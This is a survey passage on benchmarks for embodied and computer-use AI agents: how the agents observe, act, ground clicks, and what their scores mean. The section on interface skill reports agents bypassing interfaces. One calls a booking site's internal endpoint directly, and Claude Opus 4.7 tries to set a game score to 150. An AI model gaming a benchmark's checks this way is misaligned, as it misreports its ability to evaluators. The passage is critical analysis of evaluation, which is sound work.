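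*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) came close to keeping the task fixed while changing only the observation. It provides a text version of ALFRED's rooms in which the agent reads lines such as "you see a mug 1, a tomato 1" and types commands. The structured text covers only the agent's present location and the effect of its last action, so the agent has to open a drawer to learn what is inside. Researchers still use this version, and *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes it as a test of planning in a partially observable setting.

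The agent in *ALFWorld*, called BUTLER, learned its chores in text and then did them in 3D without further training. At each step in the 3D rooms:

1. An object detector finds the objects in the camera image.
2. A template turns its findings into a sentence like those in the text version.
3. The text-trained part of the agent reads the sentence and writes a command, such as "go to desk 2".
4. A controller carries out the command as a series of small movements, using a ready-made map of the furniture.

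The researchers also tested a version with perfect information about the objects in view. These are the success rates across all six types of chore:

| Version of the test | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 40% | 35% |
| 3D with perfect detection and teleporting | 37% | 26% |
| 3D with the learned detector and planned walking | 19% | 10% |

Perfect detection appears to at least double the score, but the agent that had it also jumped directly from place to place, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from seeing correctly and how much from avoiding collisions. Some chores gained far more than others. In new rooms, success rose from 16% to 60% for heating an object and putting it away, but only from 24% to 31% for moving an object.

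The agent failed most of its tasks even without any images, so recognizing objects was only part of its difficulty. The drop in performance from the text version to the perfect 3D version has other causes. One is that objects in the 3D rooms have sizes, so a large pot won't fit in a microwave that could hold it in the text version. Shridhar and colleagues also blame detection errors and collisions, even though the perfect version was supposed to have neither.

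A smaller experiment in *ALFWorld* isolates the effect of the observation better, because the researchers kept the commands and the controller the same and changed only what the decision-making part received. With sentences from the detector, the agent completed 18.8% of tasks in familiar rooms and 10.1% in new ones. With the detector network's internal image features, given as numbers, it completed 11.4% and 4.5%. With features from a standard image-recognition network, it completed 10.0% and 6.0%. An agent that received neither text nor image feedback completed no tasks.

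The sentences and the detector's features came from the same network processing the same frames, so the text agent had no better view of the room. Its advantage was that it received objects as names, which stay the same when a room looks different. The researchers found that the image-based agents learned the look of their training rooms and performed poorly elsewhere. In new rooms, though, the text agent completed only about five to eight more of the 134 tasks. The agents were also small models that learned the chores from scratch. A 2026 VLM has already learned the names of objects like mugs and tomatoes from a vast number of pictures, so the gap may be much smaller now.

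### Agents without images

Researchers can also test what the camera contributes by removing it. In a study released in 2018, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk removed the images, the instructions or both from agents in several navigation and question-answering tests. According to Shridhar and colleagues' summary, these agents still did better than random ones and could compete with the tests' original baselines. They did so because the data had regularities that an agent can exploit without looking, and because the models that did have images were weak.

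Shridhar and colleagues therefore ran the same check on ALFRED. Their blind agent completed none of the test tasks in familiar rooms, where the best seeing agent completed 4.0%. They conclude that agents need vision for these chores, which is true for whole tasks in familiar rooms but has little support from the results in new rooms. Each task has several conditions, such as "the potato is sliced". In new rooms, the blind agent met 6.6% of these conditions and the seeing agent that performed best overall met 7.0%, so the seeing agent could hardly use its images of those rooms. The blind agent met conditions by following the written directions and memorising where things like microwaves usually appear in the picture.

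Savva and colleagues found something similar in Habitat. They trained agents with different sensors to reach a given point in two collections of scanned buildings, Gibson and Matterport3D. Every agent also received exact GPS and compass readings.

| Visual input | Gibson: reached goal | Gibson: SPL | Matterport3D: reached goal | Matterport3D: SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0.42 | 35% | 0.25 |
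| Colour | 64% | 0.46 | 42% | 0.30 |
| Colour and depth | 80% | 0.70 | 53% | 0.42 |
| Depth | 89% | 0.79 | 69% | 0.54 |

SPL stands for "success weighted by path length". For each attempt it is S × l / max(p, l), where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, l is the length of the shortest route and p is the distance the agent travelled. An agent that arrives after walking twice as far as necessary gets 0.5.

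The blind agent reached the goal in 62% of the Gibson attempts, although the researchers had removed most of the nearly straight routes. It knew the direction of the goal at every step, and it learned to follow walls when something was in the way. Adding a colour camera raised its success rate by only two percentage points. After 800 million training steps instead of 75 million, colour gave a small but consistent advantage of 0.06 SPL in Gibson and 0.03 in Matterport3D.

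Depth helped much more, probably because it directly measures free space, which is all this task requires. Agents with both colour and depth did worse than agents with depth alone. Savva and colleagues suggest that colour encouraged the agents that had it to memorise how the training houses looked. Similarly, WebMall's agents often did worse when they got a screenshot as well as the accessibility tree.

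These results show that an agent can get a respectable score on a test with a camera while making little use of it. Embodied agents still need images for some tasks, such as finding a red mug, which they can't do with a compass alone. Yang and colleagues ran a modern version of the check by removing the images from EmbodiedBench.

### What the BEHAVIOR Challenge lets a robot see

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge had a separate track for robots that used privileged information. On the standard track, a robot received colour, depth, proprioception and instance segmentation, which outlines each object. On the privileged track, it could use any information from the simulator, including the exact position of every object and a 3D point cloud of the scene.

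In principle, the two tracks allow the comparison that *ALFWorld* couldn't quite make. But different teams enter different tracks with different methods, so a gap between the two winners would reflect those differences as well as the value of the information. The tracks were also less separate than they look, because the rules in BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) let teams on both use privileged information during training as long as they did without it in the evaluation.

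The same rules weaken partial observability in another way. The organisers moved the task-relevant objects and changed the robot's starting position, but left the background objects in place. A policy trained on 200 demonstrations in a house can therefore learn where the fridge is and doesn't have to look for it. The policy also received the number of the task it was doing.

The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge has a single track, in which robots receive colour, depth and proprioception. It no longer provides object outlines, so robots have to separate objects from their surroundings themselves. With only one track, the results no longer give even a rough estimate of how much perfect information would help.

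### How raw is the input?

Many 3D simulators give agents noiseless depth, perfect object outlines or an exact position. A desktop agent that works from a screenshot alone gets none of these, so its input is arguably rawer, even though people usually describe embodied agents as working from raw pixels.

An agent can also benefit from privileged information indirectly, through the software that carries out its actions. The skill-based policies of Li and colleagues chose actions from a small colour image, but the software that carried out "pick" or "place" used the object's true 3D position from the simulator.

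Among these inputs, depth and proprioception have counterparts on real robots, which carry depth cameras and measure their own joints. Simulated sensors can also be made noisier, but this noise can hurt performance. When Savva and colleagues added random errors to the depth images without retraining their depth agent, its SPL fell by 0.13 in the Gibson buildings, and at a higher noise level its SPL was only 0.12. Li and colleagues, who also tried a real robot, list camera and depth-sensor faults that OmniGibson doesn't reproduce.

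The reply is weaker for exact position, because Savva and colleagues admit that GPS is imprecise indoors and that a realistic test can't assume perfect localisation. It fails for object outlines, because no sensor produces them. A robot has to infer them from an image, so a simulator that supplies them does part of the agent's visual processing.

Some designers have removed extra information, leaving agents with little besides images. Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *EMBODIEDEVAL*, criticise tests that describe rooms in words for playing down visual grounding and spatial reasoning. Agents in their benchmark get 448 × 448 pixel images with a 90-degree view and a message reporting whether each action worked, but no data about the state of the room. In early 2025, GPT-4o completed 25% of the tasks, compared with 97% for people who were new to them.

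*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents NativeEmbodied, a benchmark that gives the agent the instruction, its past actions and camera images of 640 × 480 pixels. The 15 models tested were reasonably good at describing what was in a single frame. They were much worse at finding an object in the room and centring the view on it, which the best model, OpenAI's o3, managed in 35% of attempts. Part of that difficulty lies in controlling the movements, but the difference suggests that these models, all from 2025 or earlier, could recognise an object more easily than they could get it into view.

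Household tasks remain hard even with clean sensors. The winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge competed on the standard track, where perfect depth and outlines were available. Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge* reports that it achieved a Q-score of 26%. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* explains that the Q-score gives partial credit for each part of the goal that the robot achieves. The share of tasks it finished completely was therefore lower than 26%.

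## How a web or desktop agent acts

To press an "Add to Cart" button, an agent has to use a command that the benchmark's harness accepts. WebShop has two commands, WebArena has eleven, and OSWorld accepts almost anything a person could do with a mouse and keyboard. WebShop and WebArena handle part of each action for the agent. In OSWorld the agent has to work out where on the screen to click, but it can also open a terminal and type commands instead of using buttons.

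### Three sets of commands

WebShop's commands are `search[...]`, which submits a query, and `choose[...]`, which presses a button. The agent can search only from the start page, with a command such as `search[red shoes]`. After that it picks from whatever the current page offers:

| Page | What the agent can choose | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Results | A product's title | The product's page opens |
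| Results | Previous or next page | More results appear |
| Product | An option, as in `choose[Size 9]` | The shop selects that option |
| Product | Buy | The run ends |
| Any page | Back to Search | The start page opens |

An agent shopping for a teal fitness-tracker strap could finish in four commands: search, choose a product, choose the colour, and buy. The hard parts are wording the query and judging whether a product fits the instruction. The agent refers to buttons by name, so their position on the page doesn't matter.

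WebArena's list is closer to what people do in a browser. Besides `noop`, which does nothing, Zhou and colleagues provide these commands:

| Group | Commands |
|---|---|
| Elements on the page | `click(elem)`, `hover(elem)`, `type(elem, text)`, `press(key_comb)` |
| Tabs | `tab_focus(index)`, `new_tab`, `tab_close` |
| Addresses | `goto(URL)`, `go_back`, `go_forward` |

Here `elem` stands for an element on the page. The agent can identify it by number, as in `click [1582]`, or by screen coordinates. WebArena assigns the numbers as it goes through the DOM or the accessibility tree. The `goto` command is a mild shortcut, since an agent that can guess a page's address doesn't have to find the links to it.

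In OSWorld, the agent writes Python code for pyautogui, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard. Xie and colleagues give these examples:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `moveTo(x, y)`, `click(x, y)` | Move the mouse to a point, or click there |
| `dragTo(x, y)` | Drag to a point |
| `scroll(200)`, `scroll(-200)` | Scroll up or down |
| `write('text')`, `press('enter')` | Type text, or press one key |
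| `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` | Press a key combination |
| `keyDown('shift')`, `keyUp('shift')` | Hold a key down, or release it |
| `WAIT`, `FAIL`, `DONE` | Wait, declare the task impossible, or declare it finished |

The last three don't touch the mouse or keyboard. WAIT gives a slow program time to respond, while DONE and FAIL end the run.

Because the commands are code, an agent can put several of them in one step or repeat one in a loop. This single step selects a spreadsheet cell, enters a formula and confirms it:

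```
pyautogui.click(640, 410)
pyautogui.write('=SUM(C2:C8)')
pyautogui.press('enter')
```

The number of steps is therefore only a loose measure of effort. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the model Kimi K3 averaged just 42 steps per task but wrote about 126,000 tokens, and they suggest it attempted more in each step.

Some harnesses use a fixed menu of mouse and keyboard actions instead of free-form code. OSWorld includes one called `computer_13`, but *AgentHijack* (2026) prefers pyautogui because it takes less explaining in the prompt. *OS-Omni* supports both and uses pyautogui as the main interface on desktops, but describes a fixed menu as more suitable for reinforcement learning.

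### Fifty elements or two million pixels

On a web page with 50 numbered elements, an agent that clicks by element number has 50 possible targets, while one that clicks by pixel position on a 1920 × 1080 screen has 2,073,600.

The pixel count overstates how hard clicking is, because any pixel inside the button will do. A button 100 pixels wide and 40 high covers 4,000 pixels, or 0.19% of the screen. A random click would hit it about once in 518 tries, while a random choice of number would be right once in 50. The difference is about tenfold, rather than forty-thousandfold. It grows as targets shrink, and a random click would hit a 16 × 16 icon only about once in 8,100 tries.

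The margin for error matters more, because models don't click at random. An agent aiming at the centre of the button can be off by 50 pixels sideways but only 20 pixels up or down, which is less than 2% of the screen's height. With the icon, it can be off by 8 pixels sideways, up or down.

The harness can make a click miss its target even when the model locates the target correctly. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) reports that commercial providers shrink large screenshots before passing them to the model. Anthropic shrinks them to at most 1,568 pixels, so a point 1,500 pixels from the left of a 1,920-pixel-wide screen appears at about 1,225. If the harness doesn't convert the model's answer back, the click lands 275 pixels too far left. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes an agent that gives positions on a 1000 × 1000 grid, which the harness scales to fit a 1280 × 800 screen.

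### What numbered elements remove and rule out

When elements are numbered, the agent does little of the grounding, because a program has already located and labelled each listed button. The agent only has to match the words and copy the number. Zhou and colleagues call this an "n-way classification problem", a choice among n known options.

Jahin and Parvez tested whether models can click on an element described by its relation to another, such as the control to the right of "Save". Their 994 instructions come in pairs that use the same screenshot but reverse the relation, so a model that always clicks on the most prominent element gets one right and one wrong. None of the 19 models clicked correctly more than 32% of the time, while people choosing between the two candidate elements were right 96.9% of the time. When the researchers marked the two candidates on the screenshot, GPT-5's score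 rose from 30% to 87%.

That increase overstates the benefit of numbering, because guessing between two marked elements would already give 50%, whereas a real harness might number everything on the page. Jahin and Parvez therefore treat the result as an upper bound.

The low scores without marks are also a little suspicious. Depending on the model, 60% to 92% of the clicks landed on neither candidate. Yet Claude Opus 4.7, the best model in this test, clicks well in live tasks. Dong and colleagues found that 86.3% of its clicks in OSWorld-Pro moved the task forward. The unusual instructions and problems in converting coordinates may each explain part of the difference.

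Numbers also help only if the agent can tell which one belongs to which element, which was Qwen's difficulty in WebMall's screenshot tests.

An agent that chooses from a numbered list of elements can't point at anything the list leaves out. A browser may treat a drawing, chart or map as one element, so the agent can select the whole picture but not the end of one line in it. It also can't draw a box around a face in a photograph, because the corners of the box are points rather than elements.

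Other limits come from the commands, and training can't overcome them. WebArena's list has no drag command, even for moving one numbered element onto another. Xie and colleagues note that agents with action sets like this also can't right-click or hold down ctrl while clicking to select several items.

A harness can offer both kinds of command. In *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), the agent can move the mouse to a numbered element with `move_id(id)` or to an exact point with `move_abs(x, y)`. It also has commands for opening a program or switching to another one, so it doesn't have to search for the right icon or window.

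### ScreenSpot-Pro

Researchers can test interface grounding, usually called GUI grounding, without a live task. They give the model a screenshot and an instruction, and the model has to find the element the instruction refers to. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) does this with professional software, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB.

The examples in ScreenSpot-Pro come from people with at least five years' experience of the professional software it covers. They worked as usual while a capture tool ran in the background. They could press a shortcut key to take a screenshot, then draw a box around an element and write an instruction for it. At least two people then checked each example. The test has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot. An answer is correct if the model's point falls inside the expert's box.

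The targets are tiny, covering 0.07% of the screenshot on average, compared with 2.01% in the original ScreenSpot, which used cropped images. Some models of the time also shrank the image severely, one of them to 448 × 448 pixels. At that size, a square target covering 0.07% of the area is about 12 pixels across.

The best model tested in early 2025, OS-Atlas-7B, found 18.9% of the targets. Li, Meng and colleagues raised its score to 48.1% without retraining it. They used GPT-4o to predict where the target was likely to be (a "new" button is usually near "delete", for instance), cropped the screenshot to those areas, and ran OS-Atlas on the crops. In a comparison in *MHVF* (2026), a much simpler method reached 40.2% by cropping around OS-Atlas's first prediction and running the model again. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from enlarging the image rather than from GPT-4o's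 predictions about software layout.

Scores have risen a great deal since then:

| System | ScreenSpot-Pro score |
|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B (2025) | 18.9% |
| OS-Atlas-7B with GPT-4o-guided cropping (2025) | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools (2026) | 76.9% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B with zooming (2026) | 80.1% |
| Claude Fable 5, no tools (2026) | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with cropping (2026) | 87.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no tools (2026) | 92.7% |

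The three results without tools come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the two 2026 results with zooming or cropping come from *MHVF*. *GroundAnything* (2026) separately measured GPT-6 Astra at 93.17%. Cropping still appears to help, since GPT-5.5 with cropping scores higher than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol without tools. Specialised training helps too. GUI-Owl, a small model made for screen work, also beats GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses zooming.

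A model that scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro misses about 115 of the 1,581 targets. In a live task, a miss need not be serious, because the agent can look at the next screenshot and try again. But the agent must also decide what to click, which is a large part of the work and which ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't test.

### Clicks, drags and other mistakes in OSWorld-Pro

OSWorld-Pro evaluates live tasks in more detail than the original OSWorld, which checks only the final state. Under the original, an agent that fails at the first of ten stages usually gets the same zero as one that fails at the last. Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA gave each OSWorld-Pro task about nine subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. Annotators spent over 5,000 hours reviewing agents' runs. For each step, they recorded which subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or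 completed it.

GPT-5.6 Sol now applies the same labels to new runs. Its labels for whether an agent completed a subgoal match the annotators' in 94.1% of cases, close to the 95.6% match rate for a second person's labels.

The main score is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal, with no partial credit. Claude Opus 4.8 leads with 77.7%, slightly ahead of the newer Claude Opus 5 at 75.7%. Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld, which has different tasks that use an average of 1.34 applications, compared with 3.45 in OSWorld-Pro. The eight-point gap therefore reflects harder tasks as well as a different way of checking them. Some models drop much further. MiniMax M3 falls from 75.2% on OSWorld to 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro.

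The subgoals are more useful for finding out which actions cause trouble. This table shows how often each kind of action moved the agent closer to the subgoal it was working on:

| Model | Click | Drag or move | Keyboard | Scroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 84.1% |
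| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.0% | 44.9% | 93.0% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 74.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% |

Most of the stronger models' clicks helped, but most of MiniMax M3's did not. It repeatedly missed targets such as the x that closes a window. Every model in the table did worst at dragging and moving the mouse. Opus 4.8 improved so much over Opus 4.7 at these actions that Dong and colleagues suspect Anthropic trained it specifically to handle the pointer.

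These figures don't measure aim alone, since a precise click on the wrong menu counts as unhelpful, just like one that misses the right menu. GPT-5.6 Sol is also much less reliable at judging progress than completion. On a 100-point measure of agreement with the annotators about progress, it scores 74.7, while a second person scores 94.1. Small differences in the table may therefore mean little, but the gap between 39% and 89% for clicks is too large to dismiss.

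Some of the worst failures have nothing to do with where the agent clicks. In one task, Opus 5 took 59 consecutive steps that were irrelevant to its goal. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) classifies the failures of a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, and finds that grounding errors were the most common kind on WebForge, another online benchmark, but not on OSWorld. These results are rough because the WebForge sample had only 50 tasks and an AI system classified the failures.

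### Solving the task without the interface

An OSWorld agent can open a terminal, a window for typing commands, using only the keyboard. It can then run programs and scripts without clicking any on-screen buttons.

The research group Epoch AI examined how many OSWorld tasks allow this. One reviewer went through the 361 tasks that don't use Google Drive, and another checked a random sample of the classifications. They reached these estimates:

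- **About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal.** In one, a user wants to force a frozen word processor to quit from the command line. In another, the agent has to install an extension in the code editor VS Code, which it can do through the menus or with one typed command.
- **In about 30% more, a terminal and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking.** One such task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. The agent has to find out which file is open, but a short script can do the rest.

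Epoch AI also found agents using these routes. On the official leaderboard at the time, models with a tool for running code scored considerably higher than those limited to the interface. Even without such a tool, Claude Sonnet 4 installed Python spreadsheet packages partway through a task. OSWorld doesn't penalise this, since its scripts check only the final state.

Epoch AI's numbers also limit how much of a high score code can explain. Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0%. If it completed every task in both groups, they would account for 45 percentage points. The other 41 would have to come from the remaining 55% of tasks, which depend mainly on the interface, so it would have completed about three-quarters of those. Around 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible and require only a FAIL command. Even if all of them are among the interface tasks and Fable 5 got every one right, it would still have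 completed about 70% of the other interface tasks.

This calculation assumes Epoch AI's classification still holds. Epoch AI made the classification when the best agents scored just under 70%, and newer agents may have found scripts for tasks that seemed to need a mouse.

### Giving agents tools

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) adds 158 tools to OSWorld through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. At every step, the agent can call a tool or use the mouse and keyboard. Installing a particular VS Code extension takes at least four steps through the interface but one with a tool. Such tools are high-level actions, much like the named skills in EB-ALFRED's household tasks.

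To make the tools, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 write code for every OSWorld task and kept 72 solutions that worked. They added 192 existing tools, then removed duplicates and any tool useful for only one task. They judge that the final set makes 250 of the 361 tasks substantially more efficient. Because some of the tools began as solutions to OSWorld tasks, they may be more useful on this benchmark than tools on an ordinary computer would be.

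With a limit of 15 steps, the tools raised o3's success rate from 8.3% to 20.4%. With a limit of 50, they raised Claude 4 Sonnet's from 40.1% to 43.3%. The different limits make it unclear which model benefits more from tools, because a tool that replaces four clicks helps an agent more when it has only 15 steps. Combining tools remained difficult. On tasks that needed four rounds of tool calls, Claude 4 Sonnet completed none through the interface alone and 16.7% with the tools.

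Jia and colleagues also report that the models' "tool invocation rate" stayed low, reaching only about 36% for the strongest one. They define it as:

TIR = (nₜ + n_g) / (Nₜ + N_g)

Nₜ is the number of tasks for which a tool would help, and nₜ is how many of these the agent completed with a tool. N_g is the number of other tasks, and n_g is how many of them the agent completed without a tool.

The rate's name is misleading, because a task the agent fails lowers the rate even if the agent called the right tool. With a 50-step limit, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.3% of the tasks and had a rate of 36.6% on the leaderboard of Jia and colleagues. It therefore chose between tools and the interface as the researchers recommend in about 85% of the tasks it completed. Most of the gap between its rate and 100% comes from tasks it failed, and the rate doesn't show whether it avoided tools in those.

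### Interface skill or results

If an agent can get a high score partly by writing code, it is fair to ask whether that score says much about its ability to use an interface. Steelman Labs, which is developing its own computer-use model and so has a commercial interest in the answer, argues that it doesn't. Its examples come from OSWorld 2.0:

- To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found the internal address that handles reservations and sent its request straight there.
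- GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus both bought a train ticket in a similar way.
- To combine two images in GIMP, GPT-5.5 wrote a Python script.
- In a task that involved playing a game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set its score to 150 directly.

The argument depends on what people use a benchmark for. If they want to know how an agent will cope with other software, a hotel booking made this way is evidence that it can read code, but not that it can use a booking page. Some work can be done only through the interface, and the agent would then need a skill that the test never checked. Steelman Labs adds that bypassing the interface can have side effects, because nobody designed the software for it. It also wastes effort when a few clicks would do. Jia and colleagues, who favour tools, agree that it's unfair to compare agents that have them with agents that can only click and type.

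OSWorld scores the result of a task, not the method the agent used. Someone who asks for a hotel room likewise wants a room and doesn't care how the agent booked it. Epoch AI considers the terminal tasks appropriate for a benchmark of general computer use, because using a terminal is part of using a computer. A script is also often the better method. Few people would want an agent to fill thousands of spreadsheet cells by hand.

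This reply works when the benchmark checks for the result the user wants. That is true of the spreadsheet and may be true of the hotel room, although a direct request could skip a page that shows the cancellation terms. It isn't true of the game, because an agent can change the stored score without playing well.

Steelman Labs also makes the stronger claim that agents resort to code because they can't use interfaces as well as people can. It cites WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that require quick reactions and motor control. People succeed at more than 95% of them, and models succeed at far fewer. The weak results for dragging in OSWorld-Pro also support the claim.

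GPT-6 Astra can find more than 90% of ScreenSpot-Pro's tiny targets, and close to 90% of Claude Opus 5's clicks in OSWorld-Pro were useful. A model this good at clicking may still choose code because it writes code very well or because a script is faster. The OSWorld 2.0 examples don't show whether the agent was unable to use the booking page or found a quicker way.

One way to find out would be to rerun the same tasks with the terminal disabled and direct requests blocked. An easier check would be to report each agent's score separately for the 55% of OSWorld tasks in which, by Epoch AI's classification, scripts can't replace most of the clicking.

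## How an agent in a 3D simulator acts

In some 3D tests, an agent chooses actions such as "find an apple" from a list. In others, it has to set the angle of every joint in a robot arm. Models do much better with the list, partly because the simulator carries out most of the physical movement and partly because the list describes the room.

### Putting an apple in the bin

Embodied benchmarks use four main levels of action. To compare them, suppose a robot stands with its back to a counter and has to move an apple from the counter to a bin. It must turn around, walk 2.5 metres to the apple, turn 90 degrees and walk 2 metres to the bin. For the two kinds of arm control, the table leaves out the walking, and the apple and the bin are already within reach.

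| Level | A typical command | Fewest decisions | What the simulator does for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named skills | `find an apple` | 4 | Locates the apple and the bin, finds a path, walks, closes and opens the hand |
| Fixed steps and turns | `move forward 25 cm` | 47 | Moves the body and closes the hand around the apple |
| Hand commands | `[57, 61, 20, 10, 60, 25, 1]` | 6 | Works out the joint angles that bring the hand to that place |
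| Joint control | Seven joint angles and a grip setting | 6 | Turns each joint to the requested angle |

The four named skills are finding the apple, picking it up, finding the bin and putting the apple down. With Habitat's 10-degree turns and 25-centimetre steps, the same job takes 27 turns and 18 steps, plus one command each to pick up and release the apple. An agent that can choose how far to turn or walk needs six commands, if it judges every distance correctly.

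A command to the hand has three numbers for position, three for rotation and one for the grip. To put an apple in a bin, the agent moves the hand above the apple, lowers the hand, closes it, lifts the apple, carries it over the bin and opens the hand. If one of those positions is a few centimetres off, the fingers may push the apple away. In many tests each command moves the hand only slightly, so a task can take hundreds of commands.

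Joint control needs about as many numbers, but the agent must also work out which combination of angles puts the hand over the apple. An agent that sets the force of each motor must counteract gravity as well. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that controlling a legged robot this way in real time takes about 83 commands per second, or 830 for a ten-second movement.

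The number of decisions is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The hand command in the table comes from EB-Manipulation, the robot-arm part of EmbodiedBench. Each position number can take 100 values and each rotation number 120. Since the grip can also be open or closed, there are about 3.5 trillion possible commands, compared with at most 298 in EB-ALFRED. Many of those commands would work equally well, but the agent doesn't get a list of the ones that work.

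### EmbodiedBench

Yang and colleagues built EmbodiedBench to test movement as well as planning, since the earlier suite VisualAgentBench covered only high-level actions. Its 1,128 tasks use three of the four levels:

| Environment | Tasks | Actions | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 300 | 171 to 298 named skills | 30 |
| EB-Habitat | 300 | 70 named skills | 30 |
| EB-Navigation | 300 | Eight fixed steps, turns and camera tilts | 20 |
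| EB-Manipulation | 228 | Hand commands of seven numbers | 15 |

Of the two household environments, EB-ALFRED requires less searching. Its command "find an apple" takes the agent straight to an apple. In EB-Habitat, the agent can travel only to furniture and other places that hold things, so it may have to visit several before it finds the object. In EB-Navigation, the agent has to get close to a named object, such as a laptop, without any position data.

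Because direct arm control was so hard for VLMs, Yang and colleagues added two aids to EB-Manipulation. An object detector draws numbered boxes on the image, much like set-of-marks on a desktop, and the prompt includes the objects' estimated positions.

Some tasks are deliberately indirect. One might describe a fridge by what it does, or identify an object by its colour or by what stands next to it. The harness gives the model the current image, its past actions, text feedback and usually ten worked examples. These are the success rates of some of the 2024 models they tested, with and without images:

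| Model | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | 68.0% | 44.7% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3% | 56.3% | 24.3% | 21.1% |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 40.0% | 52.3% | 47.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4o without images | 58.0% | 56.0% | 17.4% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.0% | 32.7% | 32.8% | 4.8% |
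| GPT-4o mini without images | 31.3% | 36.7% | 8.3% | 6.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models are good at high-level tasks and struggle with low-level ones. That is clearly true of the robot arm, where GPT-4o's 28.9% was still the best score when they published results for 24 models. It is less clear for navigation, since GPT-4o did about as well there as on the household tasks. Long tasks were hard at both levels. On EB-Habitat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 96% of the basic tasks and 58% of the long ones.

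### Do high-level tasks need vision?

When Yang and colleagues removed the images, GPT-4o lost 70% of its score in navigation and 44% in manipulation. GPT-4o mini lost 75% in navigation, but the number of manipulation tasks it completed rose from about 11 to 15. An agent could still complete some manipulation tasks without images, presumably because the prompt included the objects' locations.

Images made little difference on EB-ALFRED. On tasks that identify objects by colour or shape, GPT-4o even did slightly better without images (52%) than with them (46%). The text mattered more. GPT-4o's success rate on the basic tasks fell by 10% when the researchers removed the feedback on whether each action had worked. Without worked examples, success rates on those tasks fell to around 40%.

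Yang and colleagues examined 110 of GPT-4o's failures and attributed 4% of those in EB-ALFRED to misperceiving the scene, compared with 33% in EB-Manipulation. In EB-ALFRED, the simulator finds objects for the agent, so the agent has few chances to misjudge where they are.

Planning household chores can require vision. On the 50 long tasks in EB-Habitat, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 64% to 36% without images. This drop doesn't show in the overall average because GPT-4o did better without images on some other kinds of task. GPT-4o mini completed 14% of the long tasks with or without images, but its success rate had less room to fall.

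The test also can't show whether the task doesn't need images or the model uses them poorly. Yang and colleagues ran it on two models from 2024, and a stronger model might gain more from the same images. Still, an EB-ALFRED score that GPT-4o can match without images isn't good evidence that a model understands what it sees.

### When a menu describes the room

*RoboAgent* (2026) describes an agent that extracts EB-Habitat's object categories from the benchmark's menu of valid actions. In this respect the menu resembles an accessibility tree, though it doesn't give positions.

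Choosing "pick up the apple" from a menu of named skills is the same kind of decision as choosing element 1582 on a web page. An embodied benchmark with such a menu can be as symbolic as WebArena, and OSWorld in screenshot mode requires more spatial precision than either.

The mistakes can also be symbolic. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an ALFRED task in which a DeepSeek model cleaned some soap and put it in "Bathtub". The goal required "BathtubBasin", so the model met only one of three conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same choice but then moved the soap to the basin and met all three. Choosing "Bathtub" is more like choosing the wrong one of two similarly named folders than like dropping the soap.

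EmbodiedEval also uses menus, but it is less symbolic because the agent has to use its camera to find out where to go. Each of its 328 tasks has its own menu of movements, interactions and possible answers. Cheng and colleagues prepared a network of points in each scene, and the agent moves from one point to another by choosing a direction. It can hand an object to a person only if it is already holding the object and standing next to them.

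| Type of task | Random choice | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about objects and scenes | 11.6% | 35.8% | 98.9% |
| Questions about space | 7.7% | 32.7% | 92.3% |
| Navigation | 3.4% | 31.0% | 96.6% |
| Handling objects | 0% | 10.1% | 97.8% |
| Interacting with people | 2.9% | 11.8% | 100% |
| All tasks | 5.5% | 25.0% | 97.3% |

The people in this test had the same images and the same menu of actions as the models, so GPT-4o's poor results can't be due to difficulty controlling a hand or calculating joint angles. It had to recognise things, remember where it had been and decide where to look next. The comparison shows that removing physical control doesn't necessarily make an embodied task easy. Cheng and colleagues tested no models newer than 2024, however, so the size of the gap is out of date.

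### Testing single skills in NativeEmbodied

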